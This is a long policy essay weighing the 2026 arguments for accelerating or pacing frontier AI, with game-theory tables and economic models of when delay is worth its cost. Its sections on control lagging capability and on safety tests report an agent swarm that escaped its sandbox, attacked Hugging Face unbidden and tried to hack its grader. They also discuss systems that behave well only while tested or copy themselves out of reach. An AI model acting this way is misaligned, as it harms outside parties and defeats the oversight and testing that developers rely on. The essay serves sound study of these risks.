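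People can learn from a failure only if someone survives it. The AI Futures Project points out that checking afterwards doesn't work "when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable". In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. The industry learned a great deal from the attack, which hurt nobody and did little damage. Amodei fears that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

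The accelerationists' argument here depends on small failures coming before large ones and resembling them. So far they mostly have. It is much less certain that this will continue, particularly if a more capable system can hide its faults until it can do serious harm.

Some forms of pacing would help people learn more from deployment. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably have months to use each model and find its faults before the company used it to help build the next one, which is a good reason for people who believe in learning by deployment to support the rule.

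### Who gains from controls

Sacks wrote that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. A compulsory audit, for example, could have this effect. If it costs $10 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion will hardly notice, but a start-up with revenue of $10 million can't pay.

Exemptions for small companies would solve much of this. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare companies that are not working at the frontier. An exemption is less help to a start-up that wants to reach the frontier. A cap on the level of capability would let such a company catch up with the leader, while a limit on the rate of improvement tends to preserve the leader's advantage if everyone must obey it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without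 sacrificing commercial advantage", and Sacks suspects him of wanting to preserve that kind of advantage.

Trump made nearly the opposite complaint when he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason to distrust them, but the same rules can't both bankrupt the leading companies and protect them from competition.

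The fear that governments will abuse controls is better supported. In June 2026 the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that the White House had to use export-control law because the US has no safety laws specific to AI. Under the system the AI Futures Project prefers, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the group concedes that a government could use this to punish a company it disliked. A fixed limit on computing power is cruder, but it would treat all frontier companies alike.

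An unrestricted race can concentrate power too. Only a handful of companies can afford frontier training, despite Andreessen's claim that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels". If AI research becomes self-reinforcing, the first company to automate it might leave the others behind, even without help from regulators. The argument that controls entrench incumbents therefore depends on controls concentrating power more than a race would. That might be true of badly designed controls, but Sacks's argument requires it to be true of well-designed ones too.

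### What planners cannot foresee

Like the founders of e/acc, Andreessen relies on Hayek's point that planners can know very little. Someone who restricts a technology can't know what people would have done with it, and nobody notices the loss. His best example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by the year 2000, but only about a hundred were running in the US that year. Andreessen blames "bad ideas" that effectively outlawed nuclear fission, although rising construction costs and weaker demand for electricity also stopped many plants.

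Legislators may make similar mistakes with AI. According to Lawfare, many state and federal proposals treat AI as a static, uniform technology, and their definitions may not fit the models of a few years from now.

But limiting the pace of AI requires less foresight than planning an economy. An official who sets steel output must know who needs steel, while a regulator who tells AI companies to devote 70% of their computing power to customers doesn't need to know how the customers will use it. The knowledge that matters for safety is also unusually concentrated, because a few companies can see how their unreleased models behave. Outside evaluators working inside those companies could observe this behavior too, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

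Planners' ignorance is a reason to move fast only if mistaken restrictions do more harm, or last longer, than the mistakes made by moving too fast. The history of nuclear power shows that restrictions can last a long time, but not that AI companies' mistakes will be easy to reverse.

### How accelerationists answered the events of 2026

Several of the most prominent accelerationists responded to the security incidents, and to the company heads' change of mind, by denying that there was much to fear. Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were warning of "things that won't happen". On 14 September, in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has called the risks overblown, Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world. Trump's denial is a prediction about the worst case, and it doesn't explain why agents had already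 attacked targets that nobody chose.

Sacks had a better answer when he challenged the companies to pace themselves voluntarily. He told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", and added that they had a selfish reason to be careful, since a seriously damaging cyberattack could expose them to enormous product-liability claims. OpenAI showed he was partly right when it paused training on its own later that month.

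Liability gives a company some reason for caution, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and the damage in Amodei's worst case might exceed that. A company that stops alone also risks losing customers to competitors that continue. Sacks's answer works only if each company fears lawsuits more than it fears falling behind. His remark about liability is also hard to reconcile with Trump's, because a hoax would not expose anyone to large claims for damages.

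The White House settled on something close to Sacks's position, accepting that somebody should check the models but not that anyone should build them more slowly. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on what it called "Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

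### Faster at what?

Vitalik Buterin's d/acc starts from the question of which technologies should go faster, while almost everyone else in these arguments treats AI as one thing that can go faster or slower. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002 as differential technological development, the principle that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. The order in which technologies arrive is what matters. For example, a virus that someone could engineer in ten years is much less frightening if a way to make vaccines within weeks comes first.

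Buterin judges a technology by whether it makes defending easier than attacking. In the essay that introduced d/acc, he applied this standard to physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and the spread of information. An air filter that removes viruses easily meets the standard, because it protects everyone in the room and is of almost no use to an attacker. Information is harder to judge because people often disagree about who is attacking whom. A tool for removing lies might look like censorship to someone else. Buterin therefore prefers tools that work without a central authority, which fits his wider distrust of concentrated power.

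He is open to slowing AI in some cases. In 2025 he suggested that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, if milder measures such as liability rules were not enough.

General-purpose models are the hardest case for d/acc. A model that finds security flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix them or help a criminal exploit them. Who benefits depends on who gets the model first and how quickly the hospital can install fixes. Withholding the model keeps it from both. This problem was behind the June ban on Anthropic's models, since the same skill made them valuable to defenders and dangerous in the wrong hands.

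Amodei's partial solution is to judge how people build and release a model instead of what kind of technology it is. He argues that safeguards and testing largely determine whether someone can misuse a model, and that well-built AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. This helps as long as the safeguards work. It also gives supporters of d/acc a reason to care about the overall pace, because attackers can use a new model the day they get it, while hospitals and water companies may take months to repair their systems.

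The same sorting problem comes up inside AI companies. Governments could in principle speed up safety research and slow down capabilities research, but the AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix the two, and companies know far more about them than a regulator does. The group proposes reserving some of each company's computing power for safety work and making the company publish nearly all the results. A company that used this share to improve its models would be using its own computing power to help its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. The drawback is that companies might keep their best code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the safety research less useful for the models that matter most.

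## Arguments for slowing down

Most people who want AI to develop more slowly also expect it to do a lot of good. Amodei, who hopes it will cure most major diseases, wrote the best-known essay on slowing it down. He argues that certain things ought to be ready before AI reaches a given level of capability, and that at the present speed they won't be.

### Control lags behind capability

A company can make a model more capable by spending more on computation and improving its training methods, without understanding how the resulting model works. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities that safe development requires: making new levels of capability safe, judging how dangerous a given step would be, and holding development back when that is necessary for safety. People who favour slowing down think safety methods and risk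 forecasts are falling behind capability. If both kept up, nobody would need to hold development back.

Their main evidence from 2026 is the attack on Hugging Face, which began when a system escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was testing it. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman describes that escape as the company's biggest single wake-up call. Amodei writes that OpenAI's agents behaved like a fanatically devoted collective, in which individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and that the swarm tried to hack the "grader" scoring its performance. Similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

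Opponents reply that people learn to control AI by building it. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on, so they mostly worked on theory. Some opponents of a pause concluded in 2023 that safety research can't flourish while capabilities research stands still. That would have been a strong argument against stopping in 2019, but it is weaker now because researchers could still study existing models during a halt to training. Amodei calls these models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", though it is less clear how much researchers can learn from them about much more capable ones.

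Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since added a reason for limits that would apply even if alignment research succeeded. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, they propose limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports their reasoning in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*: people might not be able to control a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

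### Failures that nobody can undo

Learning from a mistake requires a chance to try again, and some AI failures might not leave one. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), nobody can recall the copies. The same goes for an engineered virus that someone releases with a model's help, or for an AI system that has copied itself onto computers its developers can't reach.

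Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, took this argument furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them, but their methods have to work on one that is strong enough to. If the methods fail then, nobody can correct them. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers test thoroughly on the ground. Probes still fail in space for reasons the tests missed, and nobody can bring them back for repairs.

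A good safety record is also weak evidence when failures are rare and permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of models carries a 2% chance of irreversible disaster. The chance of getting through 20 generations is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Developers would probably grow more confident with each success, even though the chance of disaster over the 20 generations is about one in three.

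In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, says she thinks stopping AI too much is a tiny mistake compared with stopping it too little, because people can lift a ban. She adds that they are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

A pseudonymous writer takes the opposite view in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026). Wolajacy argues that recent progress has depended on enormous and growing investment, and that a pause would scare off investment that would be hard to bring back, leaving only gradual improvements in chips to advance AI. The writer thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

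But if chips keep improving, frontier training will get cheaper every year, and somebody will eventually be able to afford it again. So wolajacy's argument gives more reason to fear losing decades than to fear losing AI forever. Losing decades would still be terrible for people with diseases that AI could have cured, since their deaths are irreversible too. Grace's asymmetry is convincing for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help those patients.

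### Years of progress in months

AI that does AI research could shorten the time people have to react. If it made research ten times faster, a law that took 18 months to pass and enforce would take effect after 15 years' worth of progress at the old rate. By then, nobody would be using the models it was written for.

In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI compares AI speeding up AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. A chain reaction dies out if each round sets off a smaller one and explodes if each round sets off a larger one. For AI, the outcome depends on whether each generation of models speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worries that companies will release significantly more dangerous models every couple of weeks and that safety work won't keep up.

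Sceptics doubt that the feedback loop in AI research will run away. wolajacy argues that progress stops looking exponential once one allows for the growth in investment. Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. The evidence on automated research is still thin enough for informed people to disagree. But uncertainty about how strong the loop is is itself a reason to have a way of slowing it, and building one takes time.

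### Why companies race when they would rather not

A company can want everyone to go slower and still have good reason to hurry. A game with two companies shows how.

Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 10 units of profit. (All the figures are invented.) Each can either race or pace itself. If both make the same choice, they get 5 each. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Racing also makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster would hurt both companies. The expected loss to each is 2 units if one company races and 4 if both do. Subtracting these losses gives the payoffs:

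| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. So A should race whatever B does, and B should reason the same way. They both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

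If A races, it gains three units of the market in either case and adds only two units to its own expected loss. The table leaves out the losses of everyone outside the two companies, so the outcome for the public could be far worse than it looks.

Now suppose that one reckless company is enough to create most of the danger. The expected loss to each is 4 if one company races and 6 if both do:

| | B paces | B races |
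|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

A now does better by pacing if B paces. If B races, A still does better by racing, because B's racing already creates most of the danger and A can at least keep its share of the market. Each company will therefore pace without the threat of a fine, as long as it is confident that the other is pacing.

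Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The two tables differ only in how much danger a single racer creates. In the first, both countries would gain from a deal, but each would gain more by breaking it, so the deal would need penalties as well as a way for each side to check on the other. In the second, where the danger is greater, the checks alone would be enough to make restraint rational. A government that considers the risk a hoax will behave as if it were in the first table, whether or not the risk is real.

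The usual reply is that a careful company that stops alone will only let careless ones take the lead. Decker, in a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that precautions take money and time, which companies can spare only if they are ahead. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

This reply doesn't apply to a pause that everyone joins, though people often use it as if it did. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes this habit in an imaginary dialogue where one speaker keeps proposing that the US and China both stop training new models, and the other keeps warning that China would race ahead.

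The main disagreement is about what to do if no mutual pause is available. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, criticised a strategy he called "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in which worried people quit the AI companies at once and warn the public and governments. In a reply quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he wrote that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. If neither happens, he wants those companies to build very powerful AI with as large a lead as they can get, use that lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up.

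Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this fallback amounts to the nationalist plan, in which we should get there first because we are the good guys. Every company can say this about itself, and if they all do, they end up in the bottom right corner of the table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks people building something that might kill everyone need an extremely good reason not to stop.

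Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a compromise in which one company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes the research if no other company follows. In the second table, this could lead both companies to pace after the first had spent a short time at a disadvantage. In the first table, it would probably fail, but the company would lose only the time it had spent waiting. Irving admits that the company would have to judge whether others were following from ambiguous evidence, which companies don't usually like to act on.

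### Institutions need calendar time

Some work will take about the same amount of time however good AI becomes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Legislators have to hold hearings and win votes, and then an agency has to hire people who understand the subject. A worker who loses a job to AI may need a year or two to train for another, and by then AI may be doing that job too.

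Security work can also delay a model. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights.

Institutions may waste the time. The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, and three years later the US still had no national law requiring companies to test frontier models, although California had passed its own safety law. Governments often act only after a shock, so an extra year without one might produce very little. The argument for more time is most convincing for security, where a company can list the work and tell when it has finished, and least convincing for jobs, because nobody knows which ones AI will take or how long people will need to adjust.

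### Who is asking for what

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, with no end date, on training powerful AI and on research that makes it easier to build. Every major country would have to enforce the ban.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, published a shorter demand in October 2025. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The prohibition would not cover ordinary models, but the demand leaves open who would declare a consensus and at what point work on an ordinary model becomes work on superintelligence.

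*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI company employees in July 2026, says society "may need the option to buy time" and asks only for the tools to do so. Because it doesn't call for a slowdown, a person who thinks the current speed is fine could sign it without contradiction. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, although the head of Meta later opposed a coordinated slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

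In September, Amodei asked for a slowdown. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. It did not commit to the limits, which Amodei thinks require coordination and, in some forms, government help.

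Elon Musk answered that "Dario is right". Altman agreed too, and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. He said the shift towards safety would have downsides, but would be worth it to keep people confident that US companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Altman also wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, and that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026).

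The two companies' later proposals would limit different things. In his November follow-up essay, Amodei suggests a law that would limit the rate of progress by making companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on the level of capability, which would loosen as people became more confident in the safeguards.

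### Does delay make AI safer?

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter waiting period for itself, of 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that if AI were six generations away from escaping human control, six 14-day waits would delay the escape by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the proposed law would delay it by a year to a year and a half. The real delay would probably be shorter, because people and older models would continue the research during the waits.

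Häggström would normally welcome three extra months of life, but he objects that the rule only postpones the danger even though Anthropic could stop altogether. His calculation leaves out what people might do with the time, though. Two weeks may be enough for evaluators to find a serious fault in a model before it helps design its successor.

In the earlier example with 20 generations, a 2% risk per generation gives a total risk of 33%, and spacing the generations further apart does not by itself change that. If people use the extra time to bring the risk down to 1% per generation, the total falls to 18%.

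Amodei hopes that an extra year or two of alignment work would help a great deal. Lifland wants many years, because he doubts that anyone will learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence in one or two, even with AI's help. Their views are closer than they sound. If two years cut the risk from 20% to 8%, that would be the great reduction Amodei hopes for, but Lifland could reasonably still find the remaining risk far too high.

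### Changed minds and mixed motives

In January 2026 Amodei was still arguing that democracies had to move fast to outpace autocracies, while taking care to avoid a catastrophe, Semafor reported. By September he wanted them to slow down, citing the acceleration of AI research since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. Altman was also surprised by how soon an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, Fortune reports.

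These events were reasonable grounds for a change of mind, because they were new and bore directly on the risk. But the company heads were also under pressure. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in the week of Amodei's essay, an Anthropic employee resigned with a public warning of doom, and anger surged among the public and in Congress. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the change of mind was sincere or defensive.

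Amodei also had something to gain. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to concentrate "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. If all the companies slowed down together, the leader could expect to stay in front. Musk, too, had a financial interest in giving his support, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

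Self-interest might explain why the leading companies prefer a coordinated speed limit to a ban, but it doesn't explain why Yudkowsky, Hinton and Häggström want much stricter measures. Their opponents have interests too. For example, Jensen Huang, who thinks people exaggerate the risks, runs a company that sells AI chips.

The companies' voluntary sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than their written statements. Anthropic has delayed its next model. According to ABC News, OpenAI has paused training and said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. These sacrifices are real, but small compared with the danger that both companies describe. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves the decision to him and his colleagues. Karpf would take Amodei's warnings only seriously enough to stop trusting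 him with so much power.

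## Models of when delay is worth its cost

A few philosophers and economists have built models that weigh the deaths a delay would cause against the disasters it might prevent.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so not building it is also dangerous. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in the future. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes the impersonal view and asks which arrival date would make human extinction or a similar catastrophe least likely.

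### Launching now or never

Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch of superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years. Bostrom gets the second figure by assuming that medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. Suppose also that launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching then gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is better than never launching if

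(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Even with a 90% risk of immediate death, launching superintelligence would give people 140 expected years of life, compared with 40 without it. The highest risk worth taking depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, launching would be worth a risk of up to 33%.

### How long to wait

Now suppose launch can be delayed, and the risk at launch falls over time as P(t) = P₀ exp(−kt), where P₀ is the risk today and k is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before launch and m₁ after a successful one. At a constant death rate m₁, life expectancy is 1/m₁, so launching at risk P gives each person (1 − P)/m₁ expected years of life.

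Now consider waiting a short time dt longer. This has three effects on a person's expected years:

- The person lives through the wait, which adds dt.
- Safety work lowers the risk by kP dt, which adds kP dt/m₁.
- The person may die before the launch, with probability m₀ dt, which subtracts m₀ dt × (1 − P)/m₁.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains are larger than the loss. Setting them equal and multiplying by m₁/dt gives the condition for stopping:

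kP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁

The left side is how much a further year of waiting would reduce the risk. The right side is the chance of dying in that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small correction for the ordinary life lived in the meantime. Solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

P = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and k = 0.1, this is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about nine and a half years to fall to this level. About 21% of people would die during the wait, but the launch would be much safer, so a person's chance of reaching the new era would rise from 50% to 64%. Waiting until the risk fell to 1% would take 39 years, and that chance would be 37%, because most people would have died by then.

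Much faster safety progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done. If k is 1, the risk falls in three years to 2.4%, which is low enough to launch. Much slower progress also shortens the wait, because waiting then lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. If k is 0.01, a year of waiting lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived a launch. The launch threshold is then 69%, which is above the starting risk of 50%, so the best choice in the model is to launch at once. From that starting risk, no value of k gives a wait of more than about ten years.

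But the model's death rate is too high, which makes the wait too short. At 1 in 40 people a year, about 200 million would die in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are fairly young, so their deaths are decades away. The stopping condition still holds when the death rate changes, using the rate at the time. With realistic death rates, which rise as today's population ages, a risk of 50% and a k of 0.1 give a wait of roughly 15 to 20 years.

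Other ways of keeping people alive would justify an even longer wait. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most of them could expect to be alive then. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a serious gap, because the case for hurrying assumes that people have no other way to avoid dying of old age.

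### Discounting and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom accounts for this with a discount rate, which makes each year worth a fixed percentage less than the year before. At 3% a year, the centuries after a successful launch lose most of their value, and the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 97% to about 44%.

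Discounting has less effect on the wait if safety work is going reasonably well. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to 6.7 years, and adding a moderate dislike of gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 8.4 years. But if the risk falls by only 1% a year, the 3% discount rate alone changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

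The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them won't live long enough to see a safer one. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date.

### Where a pause would do the most good

So far k has been constant, but safety research might go much faster once researchers have the system they are trying to make safe. In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety progress is moderate until a system exists that is capable enough for a full launch. It is then very fast for a few weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year. It then returns to its earlier pace for several years before becoming very slow.

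On these assumptions, the best plan is usually to pause for some months or a few years after the system exists but before deploying it widely. In some cases it is also best to build the system sooner than would happen by default, because the most productive research can't begin until it exists. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan resembles the "surgical" pause that some people preferred in the 2023 debate, and it requires two things that a race could prevent: researchers must be able to study a dangerous system without losing control of it, and the system's owner must be willing to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping.

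Bostrom also models safety tests. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. Bostrom assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so the tests can expose a very dangerous system but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over would violate this assumption.

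He also warns that a badly made pause could be worse than none. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. It could push the work into secret programmes, or into the military if national security work were exempt. It could also leave a dangerous overhang, or a pause meant to be temporary could become permanent. He is least worried about a leading developer that spends its lead on extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up.

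One reader objected that much of this list describes pauses that fail, and so doesn't count against a pause that works. That is true, but governments that attempt a pause can't guarantee that it will work, so they have to consider how it might fail.

### Growth against extinction

Bostrom's benefits are mostly extra years of life. The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept in order to become richer. In the simpler of two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g but has a probability δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth having as long as its gain, g, is larger than its expected loss, δ × v. People should therefore stop when

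v = g ÷ δ

In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the yearly risk is 1%, then g ÷ δ is 10, and people should keep using AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. In that case, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if well-being has an upper limit, a standard formula implies that they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, g ÷ δ is only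 5, so they shouldn't start under either formula.

Jones's second model has a single risk at the start, after which AI raises growth from 2% a year to 10%. With the same upper limit on well-being, the highest acceptable risk is about 5%. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7%. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%, because longer lives, unlike extra money, don't quickly lose their value. Accelerationists therefore have a much stronger case for taking large risks if they argue from medicine than if they argue only from economic growth.

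Putting more weight on the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, since an enormous future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the added weight raises the acceptable risk, which can exceed 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones does not model waiting for safety work to lower the risk, but notes that waiting may be the better choice.

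Another option is to spend more on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the $10 million value that American agencies place on a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. Suppose AI brings a 1% risk of extinction within a decade, spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then about 16% of GDP every year. Most of Jones's scenarios justify at least 1%, even if future generations count for nothing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also concludes that even unlikely catastrophes justify large investments in safety. In Bostrom's terms, such spending could raise k, so each year of delay would reduce the risk more.

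### Whether standing still is safe

Bostrom and Jones both treat launching AI as the main source of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that existing technologies are dangerous too. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe, δ(A), depends on the level of technology, A. The total risk is then

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed of progress at A) dA

and the probability of surviving is exp(−X). The integral multiplies the yearly risk at each level by the time people spend there. For example, suppose people can already engineer deadly viruses but can't yet stop them, and the yearly risk is 0.5%. If the necessary defences are 40 years away, X is 0.2 and the chance of surviving until then is 82%. At double the speed the same progress takes 20 years, and the chance rises to 90%. If progress stopped before the defences arrived, the risk would continue every year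 until a catastrophe happened.

Their second argument is that a sensible government will give up more income for safety as people get richer, because an extra dollar then matters less to them and survival matters more. The yearly risk can therefore rise with technology at first and fall later, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. In their main simulation, the yearly risk is now 0.1%, peaks in about 25 years and then declines, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a small effect for such a large acceleration, although each percentage point of extinction risk would matter enormously to someone who counts the welfare of future generations.

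The result changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. The model represents this by making the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, each new technology carries the same risk however quickly people develop it. The earlier example of 20 AI generations with a 2% risk each works this way, since the total risk is 33% at any speed. If ζ is greater than 1, faster progress makes each step more dangerous, so slowing down lowers the total risk, at least without a government that responds to the danger. The worry that safety work can't keep up with new models amounts to a claim that ζ is greater than 1 for AI. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, but the worry is plausible wherever the same few researchers have to test every model.

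The argument also concerns technology as a whole. Speeding up AI while safety research, laws and security improve at their old pace is a different policy, and the paper includes an example in which such lopsided acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) revised the paper and found that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. This counts against permanent stagnation but has little bearing on whether frontier AI should take two years longer.

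Others doubt that stagnation would be so dangerous. A commenter under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier version, suspected that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the risk would drop close to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argued that if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better than moving towards that peak. The simulation's figures give this some support. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, it would take about 430 years to accumulate as much risk as the simulated world faces in its whole future.

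### Whose lives count

Most critics of Bostrom's paper accept his arithmetic but reject his choice to count only people alive today. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds that choice very unlike Bostrom, whose earlier work on the well-being of people in the far future helped found longtermism, the view that their interests should weigh heavily in present decisions.

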